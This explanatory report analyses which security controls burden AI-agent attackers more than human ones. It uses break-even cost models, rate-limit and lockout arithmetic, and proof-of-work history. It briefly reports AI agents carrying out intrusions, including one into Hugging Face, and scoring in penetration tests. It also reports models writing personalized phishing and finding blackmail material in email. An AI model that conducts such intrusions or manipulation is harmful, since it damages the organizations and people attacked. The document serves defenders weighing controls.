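# Which security defenses burden automated attackers more than human ones

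## What does it mean for a defense to burden automated attackers more?

A security control is a measure that makes it harder to use a computer system without permission, such as a password, a firewall or a lock on an account after too many wrong guesses. An attacker willing to spend enough money or time can get past most controls, and defenders have long counted on skilled attackers having little time to spare. Software has carried out parts of intrusions since at least 1988, when the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, reached about a tenth of the internet within a day. Language models can now also choose the steps, which used to take a trained person. Such an attacker still needs a lot of money or time to get past some controls, but others are much less effective against it because they relied mainly on people losing patience.

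An automated attacker is software that carries out the steps of an attack. It may be a scripted bot, which follows fixed instructions and cannot adapt when a step fails, or an AI agent, a language model that chooses its own steps, runs tools and adapts to the results. The differential burden of a defense is how much more it hinders an automated attack than a human one.

### The stages of an intrusion

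Ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt an organization's files and demand payment, follow a fairly regular sequence. *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by MalwareTech, the analyst who halted the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, describes it. The attackers first take over a single computer or account, which is worth little by itself. They then search it for credentials such as passwords, keys and access tokens (digital passes that prove a user or program has logged in). They often find the login of a technician who once connected remotely to fix something and whose account also opens many other machines. They use that login to move between systems until they have an administrator's powers over the whole network. They wait until then to steal the data or encrypt everything at once, because the ransom they can demand grows with the number of systems they hold.

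Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from a first foothold to a second system or higher privileges. The security company CrowdStrike put the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case at 27 seconds. MalwareTech points out that defenders have to do far more than raise an alert in those 29 minutes. They must notice the intrusion, decide what to do and cut the intruder off, which takes days in many organizations. An attack goes through much the same stages when no person directs it. The AI agent that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 used seven steps that the security vendor Akamai describes as long-catalogued techniques.

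### What limits bots, people and AI agents

Automation has never covered these stages evenly. Programs do much of the work of gaining first access. MalwareTech estimates that an empty server connected to the internet will receive hundreds of thousands of automated attempts a day, including credential stuffing (trying usernames and passwords leaked from one site on many others). Each attempt costs the attacker almost nothing. But scripted bots are rigid. Lohn (2026) observes in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that when every copy of a program tries the same technique, a defense that holds against one copy will typically hold against all of them, so repeating the attempt adds little.

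People do most of the work in the middle of an intrusion, when attackers search for credentials and move between systems. They can adapt, but their hours are limited. According to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the shortage of skilled labor pushed attackers either toward a few valuable targets or toward generic tools they could use against thousands. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) identifies the same bottleneck. The security firm Irregular calls the resulting assumption "attacker scarcity". Its *Offense at Scale* gives the example of a software company with 50 employees, which faces little risk of an expert intrusion, however weak its defenses, because the experts have better targets. Scarcity may have protected the company more than any product it bought, although no one there chose it as a control.

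AI agents make attackers less limited by labor, but the agents are limited by price and error. Providers charge by the token, the unit of text a language model reads or writes. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals and several AI agents test a live university network of about 8,000 machines, with permission, and scored the weaknesses they reported. Their own agent system, ARTEMIS, came second overall. Some versions of it cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional. But 18% of the better version's reports were wrong, as were 45% of the other's, while eight of the ten professionals reported nothing false. The agents also struggled with graphical interfaces, and not all of them were as persistent as people now expect agents to be. One existing system declared itself finished in under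 20 minutes and another in just under two hours, while the humans kept submitting findings throughout their time. Stronger models have since replaced these 2025 ones, so the error rates probably overstate what a defender can now count on.

An agent's cost depends heavily on the length of the task. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that attempts at self-contained hacking puzzles cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, with up to 50 million model tokens allowed for each. A complete intrusion costs a good deal more. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the 32-step attack on AISI's cyber range, a network built for testing attacks safely, would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed it in three of ten attempts. MalwareTech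 multiplied the token budget by the token price to estimate a cost of $2,500 to $12,500 per attempt, or roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success. At the university experiment's rate of $60 an hour, the human expert would cost $1,200. On these rather crude figures from spring 2026, the person was the cheaper attacker for a long intrusion, provided they succeeded on the first or second try.

MalwareTech is more broadly skeptical, arguing that the usual routes through a company network vary so little that an ordinary script could follow them, and that criminals have not written one because they already succeed often enough by hand. As of September 2026, the analyst had seen few criminals adopt AI agents for this work. If MalwareTech is right, defenders assessing how a control fares against software should consider ordinary scripts as well as the most capable models.

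### Friction, hard barriers and the break-even rule

Friction is a control that makes an attack slower or more tedious without making it impossible. Examples include a rate limit, which caps how many requests or login attempts a system accepts in a given time, and putting a service on an unusual network address, which a thorough search will still find. A hard barrier blocks the attack, however patient or fast the attacker is. MalwareTech's examples of barriers include a Windows feature that isolates login secrets so that an intruder searching the machine finds nothing usable, and firewall rules that stop employees' computers from connecting to one another.

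Other controls are harder to classify as friction or barriers. Interactive verification requires a response at the moment of access, such as solving a puzzle, entering a code or touching a security key, and its effect depends on who or what can supply that response. A device-bound credential is a login secret tied to one piece of hardware. A copy doesn't work elsewhere, so the credential is a barrier to anyone who steals only a copy. A short-lived credential doesn't hinder an attacker until it expires, after minutes or hours, and then it becomes a barrier.

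The economics fit in one line. Let *v* be what the attacker gains from a success, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, *c* the cost of an attempt and *k* the cost that the control adds to it. An attack pays only if

*pv* > *c* + *k*

Dividing both sides by *p* gives the same rule in terms of cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. This must stay below *v*. Friction mainly raises *k*. A hard barrier reduces *p* to zero along the path it removes, so no attempt there is worth making, however cheap.

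In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026) derive an equivalent condition from a game between attackers and defenders. An attack becomes unprofitable once the chance that the defense blocks it exceeds 1 − *c*/*v*, where *c* is the cost of an attempt and *v* is the value of a success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a success is worth $1,000. To make the attack unprofitable, the defense must block more than 99% of attempts if each costs $10, but more than 99.95% if each costs $0.50. Cheaper attempts therefore hurt the defender even when each is no more likely to succeed, because a success rate that was once too low to be profitable can become high enough.

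The rule assumes an attacker who wants money and can estimate the odds. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same inequality, with an added term for the attacker's doubt about whether the prize is genuine, and identifies where it fails. For an attacker on a mission, such as a state's intelligence service, *v* is effectively unlimited and no added cost will deter the attack, but the defender can still delay it and gather information. Opportunistic attackers who sweep the internet expect little from any one target, so a modest cost can be enough to deter them.

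### A worked example

In an invented example, a human attempt costs $10, mostly in working time, and an AI agent's attempt costs $0.50, mostly in model tokens. The defender can add a flat charge of $1 per attempt or a tedious step that doubles the work.

| Cost per attempt (invented) | Human | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| No control | $10.00 | $0.50 |
| Flat $1 charge | $11.00 | $1.50 |
| Step that doubles the work | $20.00 | $1.00 |

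The flat charge adds 10% to the human's cost and triples the agent's. If the expected return, *pv*, is $1.20 per attempt (for example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,200), an agent facing neither defense makes $0.70 per attempt on average. The flat charge stops the agent by raising its cost to $1.50. The tedious step does not, because it raises the cost only to $1.00. A human would not attack at that return even without either defense.

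Now suppose the expected return is $15. The tedious step turns the human's $5 profit into a $5 loss, while the agent continues at a cost of $1. The flat charge stops neither of them. A defender who added the tedious step to discourage attacks in general would deter only the human attackers.

Some evidence supports the assumption that tedium that doubles a human's costs also doubles an agent's. AISI's *More compute, more capability* examined 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks and found that the fewest model tokens any agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, though with wide scatter. Tedious work therefore does raise an agent's costs, but the added cost is much lower than it is for a human.

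The example makes two simplifications that matter. It holds *p* fixed, but each added step gives an agent another chance to make a mistake. If the agent completed the tedious step only four times in five, its expected return would fall from $15 to $12, still far above its cost. The example also sets the human's cost at twenty times the agent's, but the hourly rates that Lin and colleagues report differ by a factor of about three. A fixed fee burdens agents more, relative to humans, when the gap in cost is wider, and if an agent attempt cost $3, the flat charge would raise that cost by only a third.

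The two controls take different resources from an attacker. A fee weighs most on whoever makes many cheap attempts, while a tedious step takes a person's paid time and attention but uses only a few more of an agent's tokens. Waiting has a similar effect to tedium, since a one-hour lockout idles a human operator but software can turn to another target meanwhile. When a control requires new identities, such as a fresh account for every hundred requests, each identity costs everyone about the same, so the burden falls on attackers who need to make many requests.

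Requiring physical presence, such as a touch on a security key, may stop automated and human attackers alike, because neither software nor a criminal in another country can touch a key on an employee's desk. The differential burden is then close to zero, even though the requirement is a very strong control. A large differential burden is useful to know about, but it does not by itself make a control worth buying.

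### The dispute over friction

Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense*, published on April 10, 2026, separates controls that add friction from those that are hard barriers. The friction controls include rate limits, extra network hops (intermediate machines that an intruder must pass through), services on unusual ports (the numbered channels on which a computer accepts connections) and login codes sent by SMS. Anthropic considers these much less effective against an adversary that can grind through tedious steps. It recommends controls that hold "even when the attacker has unlimited patience": credentials bound to hardware, access tokens that expire, and removing network paths rather than making them inconvenient. Anthropic says it ranked its advice by which controls its staff had seen hold and which they had seen degrade, but it gives no measurements for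 either. It also has a commercial interest in how capable readers think its models are, and it announced Claude Mythos Preview the same week.

Expiring access tokens are a slightly awkward fit among the barriers. A thief can use a stolen token as well as its owner can until it expires, so expiry favors attackers who act quickly, as automated ones can.

David Bianco, a researcher at the security group Cisco Talos, makes a similar argument about cost in *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security*. If an attacker can run a thousand attempts for pennies, he argues, making each attempt slightly more expensive changes little, so defenders should target what remains scarce: the attacker's time, infrastructure that needs human attention to replace, and tools that lose their value once exposed. The break-even rule only partly supports this. When a thousand attempts cost pennies, adding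 even one cent to each multiplies the total cost many times over. Bianco's argument holds when the expected return per attempt is dollars, but not when it is a fraction of a cent, as it may well be in bulk credential stuffing.

trackr.live's unsigned post *Countering Adversary AI Agents That Run the Whole Operation* argues that rate limits are a natural brake on agents. An autonomous loop cannot run faster than the answers it receives, so throttled sessions and extra login checks take away the speed that made the agent worth using. The post adds that agents sometimes invent credentials and keep trying them, where a person would back off after two failures, and so run into limits that an ordinary user never meets. It reports no tests, but its argument holds with the figures above. At a profit of $0.70 per attempt, an agent that makes 10,000 attempts a day earns $7,000, and one held to ten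 attempts earns $7. The limit leaves *c*, *k* and *p* unchanged but reduces the number of times the attacker can collect. A person who could manage only ten attempts a day would not notice it. Whether the cap restricts an attacker depends on what it counts, since an attacker with many accounts may face many separate caps.

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, offers the strongest reason to keep friction. Lohn's *Defense in Depth* (2019) had already distinguished two ways of layering imperfect defenses. A blockade uses enough defenses that no attacker gets past them all. A delay strategy uses defenses to slow the intruder until someone discovers and removes the attack, so none of them needs to hold. Under delay, the chance that an attacker clears *n* defenses unnoticed is e^(−λτn), where τ is the time each defense takes to overcome and λ is the rate at which the defender detects intruders.

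Suppose an attacker must overcome five defenses, each of which takes as long to overcome as the defender takes, on average, to notice the attack. The chance of getting through unseen is then under 1%. An automated attacker that moves ten times as fast, against a defender who has not sped up, gets through unseen about 61% of the time. A throttle that restores the original pace brings that chance back under 1%. Lohn counts the ability to slow attackers down on purpose, through human approval for risky actions, throttled transfers and account lockouts, among the defender's few advantages in speed, because attackers cannot easily slow defenders in return.

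By the same formula, Anthropic's skepticism is justified when nobody is watching, because λ is then zero and the attacker's chance of getting through is 100% however long each step takes. Friction then adds only to the attacker's running expenses, which are low for software. The slow response that MalwareTech complains about has the same effect in practice. An organization that needs 30 minutes to contain an intruder gains nothing from an instant alert when the average breakout takes 29. A throttle that stretched those 29 minutes to two hours would let that organization contain the intruder in time, but it wouldn't help one whose staff read their alerts the next morning.

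## Why would a small added cost stop an attacker who works at scale?

Attackers who send the same thing to millions of people earn almost nothing from each of them. The operators of one spam campaign, which researchers described in 2008, sent 350 million emails and took in about $2,800, or 0.0008 cents per email. If each email had cost them 0.01 cents, they would have spent $35,000. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) uses the campaign as an example in an economic model of internet crime, which explains why such a small charge matters to these attackers but does little against others.

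### Scalable and targeted attacks

In the model, an attacker's reward is *NYV*, where *N* is the number of people reached, *Y* is the yield (the share of them who fall victim) and *V* is the average value taken from each victim. *Y* and *V* correspond to *p* and *v* in the break-even rule. An attack is scalable if reaching twice as many people costs far less than twice as much, as with spam. It is non-scalable, or targeted, if the cost also doubles, because each target takes some work.

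Scalable attackers can't afford to pay a person to work on each target. In an experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email, which tricks the reader into giving up a password or similar secret, and 4.5 times as many, 72%, fell for a personalized one. For the spam campaign, however, the same improvement would bring in only a few thousandths of a cent more per email, and Herley estimates that the sender could spend at most $0.00002 personalizing each one. Nobody will do useful work for that amount, so software has to do all of it.

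Targeted attackers have the opposite problem. At an hour of minimum-wage work per target, the same $2,800 reaches 386 people. With *s* for scalable and *t* for targeted, and equal spending on both sides, the targeted attacker does at least as well only if

*Y*ₜ/*Y*ₛ ≥ (*N*ₛ/*N*ₜ) × (*V*ₛ/*V*ₜ)

If a scalable attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people, a targeted attacker who takes 1,000 times as much from each victim must succeed ten times as often to earn as much. A higher success rate alone is unlikely to make up the difference, so targeted attackers need victims of well above average value. Such victims exist only where a few people hold most of the value, and the attacker must be able to tell who they are. Wealth is concentrated enough, since according to Herley fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth. Attacking anyone else lowers the targeted attacker's return,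 so most people never experience a targeted attack, including many on whom it would work.

Profitable targets are hard to identify in advance. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, considers an attacker who chooses targets by outward signs, such as address or occupation. If one target in 10,000 would be profitable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, those signs must be about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

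### Why so many weak accounts escape

Around 2010, fewer than 5% of internet users had an account hijacked in a given year, although about 90% reused passwords and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as one. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, set out to explain the gap. People often describe security as a weakest-link problem, in which you are only as safe as your worst habit. That is accurate if an attacker has singled you out. An attacker who goes after a whole crowd faces a sum-of-effort defense, in which the care that people take on average decides whether the attack pays. The expected gain is

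(1 − *s*) × Σ*pᵢGᵢ* − *C*(*N*)

Here *pᵢ* is the chance that the technique works on person *i*, *Gᵢ* is what the attacker gains from that person, *s* is the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud afterward, and *C*(*N*) is the cost of attacking all *N* people. If the total is negative, the attacker gives up the technique, which spares everyone, including people who took no precautions.

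Florêncio and Herley give the example of a bank account holding $100, with the owner's dog's name as the password. They suppose that 1% of customers do this, and that a script can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people tried. If a hundred attackers have the same idea, they all get into the same account and have to split the $100, so each can expect a ten-thousandth of a cent per person tried. The practice is bad but too rare for anyone to make money from it, so Florêncio and Herley conclude that diversity among users matters more than the strength of any one habit. The attacker can't target only the careless customers, because the only way to find them is to attack everyone.

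### What changes when an AI agent does the tailoring

Both arguments depend on the work for each target being expensive, but language models have made some of it cheap. In a field experiment with 7,741 participants, researchers used a model to look up each person on the web and write them a personalized phishing email. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, reports that this cost about $0.03 per email and drew 2.4 times as many clicks as generic phishing. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* reports almost three times as many, though a click does not necessarily lead to a theft. Emails written by people still did best, but nobody can produce those in such numbers or at that price.

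Three cents is still more than a thousand times Herley's ceiling, so the spammers of 2008 would have lost money paying it. But it is only about 1/240 of the cost of an hour of minimum-wage labor. The new attack is still non-scalable by Herley's definition, because twice as many emails cost twice as much, but it makes sense against people no human attacker would have spent an hour on.

This example uses an invented population of a million targets, a few worth a great deal and most worth very little. As in the earlier example, each attempt costs $10 for a human and $0.50 for an AI agent. Every attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success.

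| Value of a success | Number of targets | Expected return per attempt | Human, $10 | Agent, $0.50 | Agent with $1 charge, $1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | 100 | $120 | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| $12,000 | 1,000 | $12 | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| $1,200 | 10,000 | $1.20 | Loses | Pays | Loses |
| $120 | 100,000 | $0.12 | Loses | Loses | Loses |
| $12 | 888,900 | $0.012 | Loses | Loses | Loses |

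A human attacker has 1,100 targets worth attacking, and the agent has 11,100. The $1 charge removes the 10,000 extra targets from the agent's list and leaves the human's list unchanged. But the agent's total profit falls only from $30,450 to $22,350, because most of it comes from the richest targets. Protecting the $12,000 targets would take a charge of more than $11.50. Small charges therefore protect small targets but probably do little for an organization with much to lose.

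If the agent's cost fell to $0.05 per attempt, the 100,000 targets worth $120 each would also become profitable, and a charge of $0.08 would protect them. The 10,000 more valuable targets would need a charge of more than $1.15, where $0.71 was enough before. The charge needed rises as attacks get cheaper, but it never has to exceed the attacker's expected return per attempt.

The table also assumes that the attacker knows what each target is worth. An attacker who didn't know would have to attack everyone and collect the average return, which is just under six cents per attempt. This is the sum-of-effort defense, and it makes attacks unprofitable for both the human and the $0.50 agent. An agent that costs $0.05 per attempt could still attack all million targets for a profit of about $8,700. A charge of one cent per attempt would turn that profit into a loss.

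The attacker could instead research targets first and attack only the worthwhile ones. If the agent spent $0.03 researching each target, as in the phishing experiment, it would pay $30,000 to find the 11,100 worth attacking and then earn $30,450 from them. Adding even a tenth of a cent to each lookup would wipe out the $450 gain, so a charge on searching can matter as much as a charge on attacking.

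Cheap agents also weaken the sum-of-effort defense by adapting to each target. Florêncio and Herley assumed that mass attackers use one technique on everybody because choosing a technique for each person costs too much. An agent that can look for each person's particular weak point brings back the weakest-link problem. People who were safe because their bad habits were unusual lose some of that protection, but not all of it. The dog's-name attack would return a hundredth of a cent per person even without rival attackers, so an agent costing three cents per person would have to check for about 300 equally rare weaknesses at once, or find accounts worth $30,000, to break even.

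The other two terms in the formula don't depend on the cost of the attack. Rivals still have to share whatever they all find, and banks can still reverse fraudulent transfers. If providers stopped 90% of thefts, the agent in the table would lose the same 10,000 targets as under the $1 charge, but its profit would fall by 94%, to $1,850.

Attackers also used to have trouble turning access into money. Herley points out that thieves with stolen bank passwords need money mules, people who pass on the proceeds before the bank can reverse the transfer, and that mules are scarcer than passwords. Most other accounts were worth almost nothing. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), Carlini and colleagues had a language model read the Enron emails, a large public archive of a failed company's internal mail. Without human help, it found highly sensitive personal information that a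 criminal could use for blackmail, including an executive's affair. If software can find a secret in an ordinary mailbox, the values in the bottom rows of the table go up. Carlini and colleagues judged some of their attacks too expensive to use widely in 2025, but expected the incentive to grow as models became cheaper.

### Stacking four charges

Singh, Roy and Pushkala (2025), in *Security Without Detection*, apply this idea to small internet-connected devices, such as sensors, that have too little memory for most security software. A gateway in front of the devices makes clients without a valid certificate solve a computational puzzle before getting a response, and wait after each failure, with the wait doubling each time. It also mixes decoys into the data it returns to these clients and pads its responses so that stealing data uses more bandwidth.

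They tested it on an isolated network of 20 devices, with four kinds of attack and 30 trials of each. Every attack succeeded when there was no defense. With the middle of three settings, the results were:

| Attack | Slowdown | Success rate | Attacker's cost | Defender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 32× | 62% | $147 | $0.82 |
| Mapping the network | 49× | 38% | $89 | $0.51 |
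| Stealing data | 373× | 8% | $412 | $0.79 |
| Controlling infected devices remotely | 560× | 12% | $523 | $1.02 |

An ordinary rate limit slowed attackers by a factor of three. All four mechanisms together slowed password guessing 32-fold, which is better than any one of them alone but perhaps not as good as Singh and colleagues suggest. They compare the 32-fold slowdown with the sum of the separate slowdowns, about 15. Independent slowdowns should multiply, and their product is about 62, so the combination achieved roughly half of that.

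The cost ratios, between 174 and 521 to 1, look very favorable to the defender, but nearly all of the attacker's cost is waiting time priced at $50 an hour. In the paper's worked case of 10,000 password guesses, the eight-second delays add up to about 29 hours. The paper's inputs give $1,444 for that time and $0.32 for computing, although it prints $144 and $3.20. The $50 rate may be fair if a person has to sit through the delays, but a program can wait at almost no cost. At $0.01 an hour, the paper's rate for the defender's own computer, the waiting costs $0.29 and the whole attack about $0.61, less than the $0.82 reported for the defender. At that rate, the delays burden human attackers far more than automated ones, though they still limit how many guesses a program can make on one device.

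The defenses slowed an attacker who adapted to them by a factor of only 4.2, but that attacker also used eight times the resources and lost money on targets worth less than $500. This is consistent with small added costs protecting low-value targets. The defenses burdened legitimate users only lightly. Requests took 18 milliseconds longer under the mildest setting, and 2.7% failed under the harshest.

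Singh and colleagues also replayed recorded traffic from real malware, but replayed traffic can't show whether an attacker would adapt or give up. They didn't test any AI agents. They recommend the system against profit-seeking attackers who stand to gain less than $10,000 and need many interactions, and consider it less suitable against insiders or attacks that need only one attempt.

### What cheaper bug-finding leaves expensive

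AI has also made it cheaper to find flaws in software, but that does not necessarily mean every added cost to attackers now matters less. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that the savings are uneven. They use "bugonomics" to mean the economics of finding, proving and fixing security bugs, and they separate the cost of generating a suspected bug from the cost of confirming it, showing that it has real impact, and packaging and shipping a fix.

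Pesoli and colleagues take their figures from Anthropic's and Mozilla's public reports from spring 2026. A thousand runs of Claude Mythos Preview cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, or at most $417 to $833 per finding if "several dozen" means 24 to 48. With an earlier Claude model, Anthropic submitted 112 reports of possible bugs in Firefox, and 22 were genuine vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that expert checking could add $255 to $2,545 per genuine vulnerability, so confirming a bug may well cost more than finding it.

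Turning a bug into a working attack was harder still. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000 in total, produced two crude exploits that worked only in a test browser with some protections removed. A reliable exploit against a well-defended product can be worth far more, and one broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits in 2024. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, and Pesoli and colleagues acknowledge that future systems may shorten the later stages too.

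Attackers switch to the cheapest reliable method, and a stolen password is often cheaper than a new exploit. Of the breaches that the telecoms company Verizon analyzed for its 2025 report, 22% began with abused credentials, 20% with an exploited vulnerability and 16% with phishing. Florêncio and Herley had already made a similar argument about payment cards. Researchers had found a way around the PIN check on European cards, but thieves had little reason to use it while European shops still accepted American cards that needed no PIN.

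An attacker can limit the effect of a charge on one method by switching to another. Suppose that guessing passwords earns an attacker $5 per target and phishing earns $4. If a defender adds a $2 charge to login attempts, the attacker switches to phishing and loses only $1. The defender gets the full effect only by making the alternatives more expensive too. Cheaper bug-finding matters here if it makes exploits the attacker's next-best option, and the evidence so far is mixed. About 29% of the vulnerabilities first known to be exploited in 2025 were attacked on or before the day they were published, but attackers had used only about 1% of that year's published vulnerabilities by the end of the year, so there was no general shortage of bugs.

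### Attackers who don't fit the model

The model depends on attackers giving up when they lose money. Herley observes that press accounts describe easy billions, while the most detailed study of spam estimated that all spammers combined earned tens of millions of dollars a year. People who believe the press accounts will attack even when the average attacker loses money, and they still harm their victims. AI agents may make this worse, because a failed attempt that once took a beginner months of work can now cost a few dollars in model tokens. An added cost deters such people only after they have paid it often enough to notice.

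Attackers also don't know their returns in advance. To learn what profitable victims look like, they need a good sample of them, which they can get only by attacking. This uncertainty has protected many people. An agent that can research thousands of targets for a few cents each makes the learning cheaper, but it still has to find out which attacks make money.

Stolen computing weakens some charges much more than others. If attackers run a puzzle on hijacked machines, someone else pays for the electricity. A thief who uses hijacked machines gives up the chance to sell them, but Herley cites a market price of only $100 to $180 per thousand. Singh and colleagues count a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) of 100 computers as a hundredfold increase in the attacker's cost, yet at those prices it would cost between $10 and $18. Stolen or subsidized access to a language model also removes the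 attacker's bill for model tokens. A fixed fee still works if the attacker has to pay it with something the theft did not supply.

No added cost deters a state set on a particular target, and Florêncio and Herley's analysis also excludes attackers driven by revenge or curiosity. But even a state has limited staff and must rank the targets that matter less to it. Cheap agents let it attack more of them, though added costs might still reduce that number somewhat.

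Lohn's model doesn't depend on the attacker's motive. It assumes that each attacker keeps trying, learns from every failure and never has to overcome the same defense twice. If 15 defenses each take about 20 attempts to break, and the defender notices 5% of attempts and then removes the intruder and repairs the defenses, the chance that any of 100,000 such attackers gets through is below 5%. Doubling the number of defenses, the attempts each one takes or the detection rate lowers that chance to about one in a hundred million. The calculation favors the defender by treating the 15 defenses as separate obstacles, because in a real company one stolen administrator login may open several at once.

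## Do rate limits, lockouts and computational charges slow AI agents?

Who a rate limit slows depends on what the service counts. An online shop might allow ten wrong passwords an hour on each account and a hundred login attempts an hour from each internet address. An attacker who tries one password on thousands of accounts from a single computer would hit the address limit without coming near the account limit. A lockout is stricter, because the service refuses all further attempts after a set number of failures.

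| The service counts per | What the limit restrains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Many guesses at one person's password | A few guesses at everybody's |
| Source address | One machine making many requests | The same requests spread over many machines |
| Session (the time between logging in and out) | Bulk searching or downloading in one sitting | A user who logs in again |
| Whole service | The total, whoever sends it | Slow attacks that stay under the total |

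An attacker can spread login attempts over thousands of accounts without reaching the limit on any of them. The reference entry *Rate Limiting* therefore recommends keeping several counts at once, including one for each block of neighboring IP addresses, each network operator and each device.

### Online and offline guessing

The US standards agency NIST writes the login rules for federal agencies, and many companies follow them too. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require services to allow no more than 100 consecutive failed logins on one account. OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, from a nonprofit that publishes software security standards, sets the maximum at 100 an hour. The hourly limit allows 876,000 guesses a year at the same account, whereas a count of consecutive failures resets only when the owner logs in.

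Rate limits and lockouts apply only to online guessing, in which every guess passes through the service. A service normally stores passwords as hashes, the outputs of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. A thief who copies the password file can hash guesses on another computer, where the service can't count them, and look for a match.

Eight random lowercase letters allow about 209 billion passwords. Trying them all online at 100 an hour would take 238,000 years. A thief who has stolen the password's hash can guess offline, and a computer making 50 million guesses a second, a realistic speed for a fast hash function, would need 70 minutes. A deliberately slow hash function defends against this. If each guess takes a tenth of a second, the same computer needs about 660 years, while the account's owner waits an extra tenth of a second at login. A thief with a thousand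 computers would still finish in eight months, so slow hashing protects strong passwords much better than weak ones.

### Ten guesses at a million accounts

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of a service's million users have chosen one of the ten most common passwords. An attacker who tries all ten on every account gets into 10,000 accounts, and no account records more than ten failures, a tenth of what NIST allows. NIST's limit prevents an attacker from making many guesses at one account, but not from making a few guesses at each of many accounts. A lockout after five failures would only make the attacker come back later for the other five guesses.

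The attack takes ten million attempts, so only software can carry it out. A person taking ten seconds per guess would have to type nonstop for more than three years. Limits on breadth therefore burden automated attackers almost exclusively. If the service accepts 100 attempts an hour from each address, the attack takes 11 years from one address, two weeks from 290 and ten hours from 10,000. A cap of 20,000 failed logins a day across the whole service would stretch it to 500 days however many addresses the attacker had. But honest users' mistyped passwords would also count toward the cap, and an attacker could use it up early in the day and lock those users out.

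Banning the ten passwords takes less effort and works better. NIST requires services to keep a blocklist of common passwords, long enough to cover the ones an attacker is likely to guess before reaching the attempt limit. It also says that a very long list adds little, because the limit already makes guessing less common passwords online too slow. In the example, the attacker would have to move on to the next ten most common passwords, which open fewer accounts. Neither blocklists nor attempt limits do much against credential stuffing, where the attacker already has a password that may be right and needs only one attempt per account.

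Strict lockouts also let anyone shut users out of their accounts on purpose. CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, which reproduces NIST's rules for federal contractors, explains that most automatic lockouts are temporary for this reason. If an account locks for 15 minutes after five failures, keeping its owner out takes 480 wrong guesses a day. A person would soon tire of that, but a script could do it to a whole company. In ARIN's *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16* (2020), an anonymous user raised the same concern and asked the registry, which manages North American internet addresses, to stop locking accounts after five failures and move closer to NIST's limit of 100. The user suggested lengthening the wait after each failure instead, which slows a guesser without shutting the owner out for long.

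### Making the sender compute

A service can also charge for each request instead of limiting the number of requests. Collecting real payments is a nuisance, so Dwork and Naor, in *Pricing via processing or combatting junk mail* (1992), proposed requiring computation instead. Before sending an email or using a shared resource, a computer would have to evaluate a function that is "moderately hard, but not intractable". They suggested three such functions, including finding square roots modulo a prime number. Someone who writes a few emails a day wouldn't notice the work, but someone sending millions would need a great many computers.

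The best-known version of proof-of-work, Adam Back's hashcash from 1997, requires the sender to find a string whose hash begins with a certain number of zeros. There is no known shortcut, so the sender has to try one value after another, while the recipient checks the answer with a single hash. The string includes the recipient's address and the time, so a spammer can't reuse one answer for everybody. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes a related use called client puzzles, in which a server sets aside memory for a connection only after the client has solved a puzzle, so attackers can't exhaust the server with empty requests.

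The hard part of a computational charge is deciding how much work to require. Laurie and Clayton calculated this amount for email in two ways in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004).

Laurie and Clayton first asked what would make spam unprofitable. A machine for sending spam cost at most $1 a day to run, with 50 cents for hardware, 25 for electricity and up to 25 for the connection. Spammers charged their customers about 0.005 cents per email, so each machine had to send 20,000 emails a day to break even. A puzzle that took about 4.3 seconds per email would limit a machine to roughly that number and keep it from making a profit. But spammers had once charged 0.1 cents, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return, because some advertisers made $50 or more on a sale. They also assumed that spammers would want to earn $1 a day from each machine on top of its costs. At 0.1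 cents per email, that would take 2,000 emails a day, and a puzzle of about 43 seconds would keep a machine from sending more.

An average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so a limit of 2,000 a day would be 33 times normal use. Spammers would buy fast machines while everyone else used what they had, and even the fairest puzzles then available ran four times as fast on the best machines as on the slowest. This difference in speed cut the margin to about eight times normal use.

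Their other calculation assumed that spammers use a million hijacked machines. Cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would then require a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve, which would limit each machine to 250 emails a day. That limit is only about four times ordinary use.

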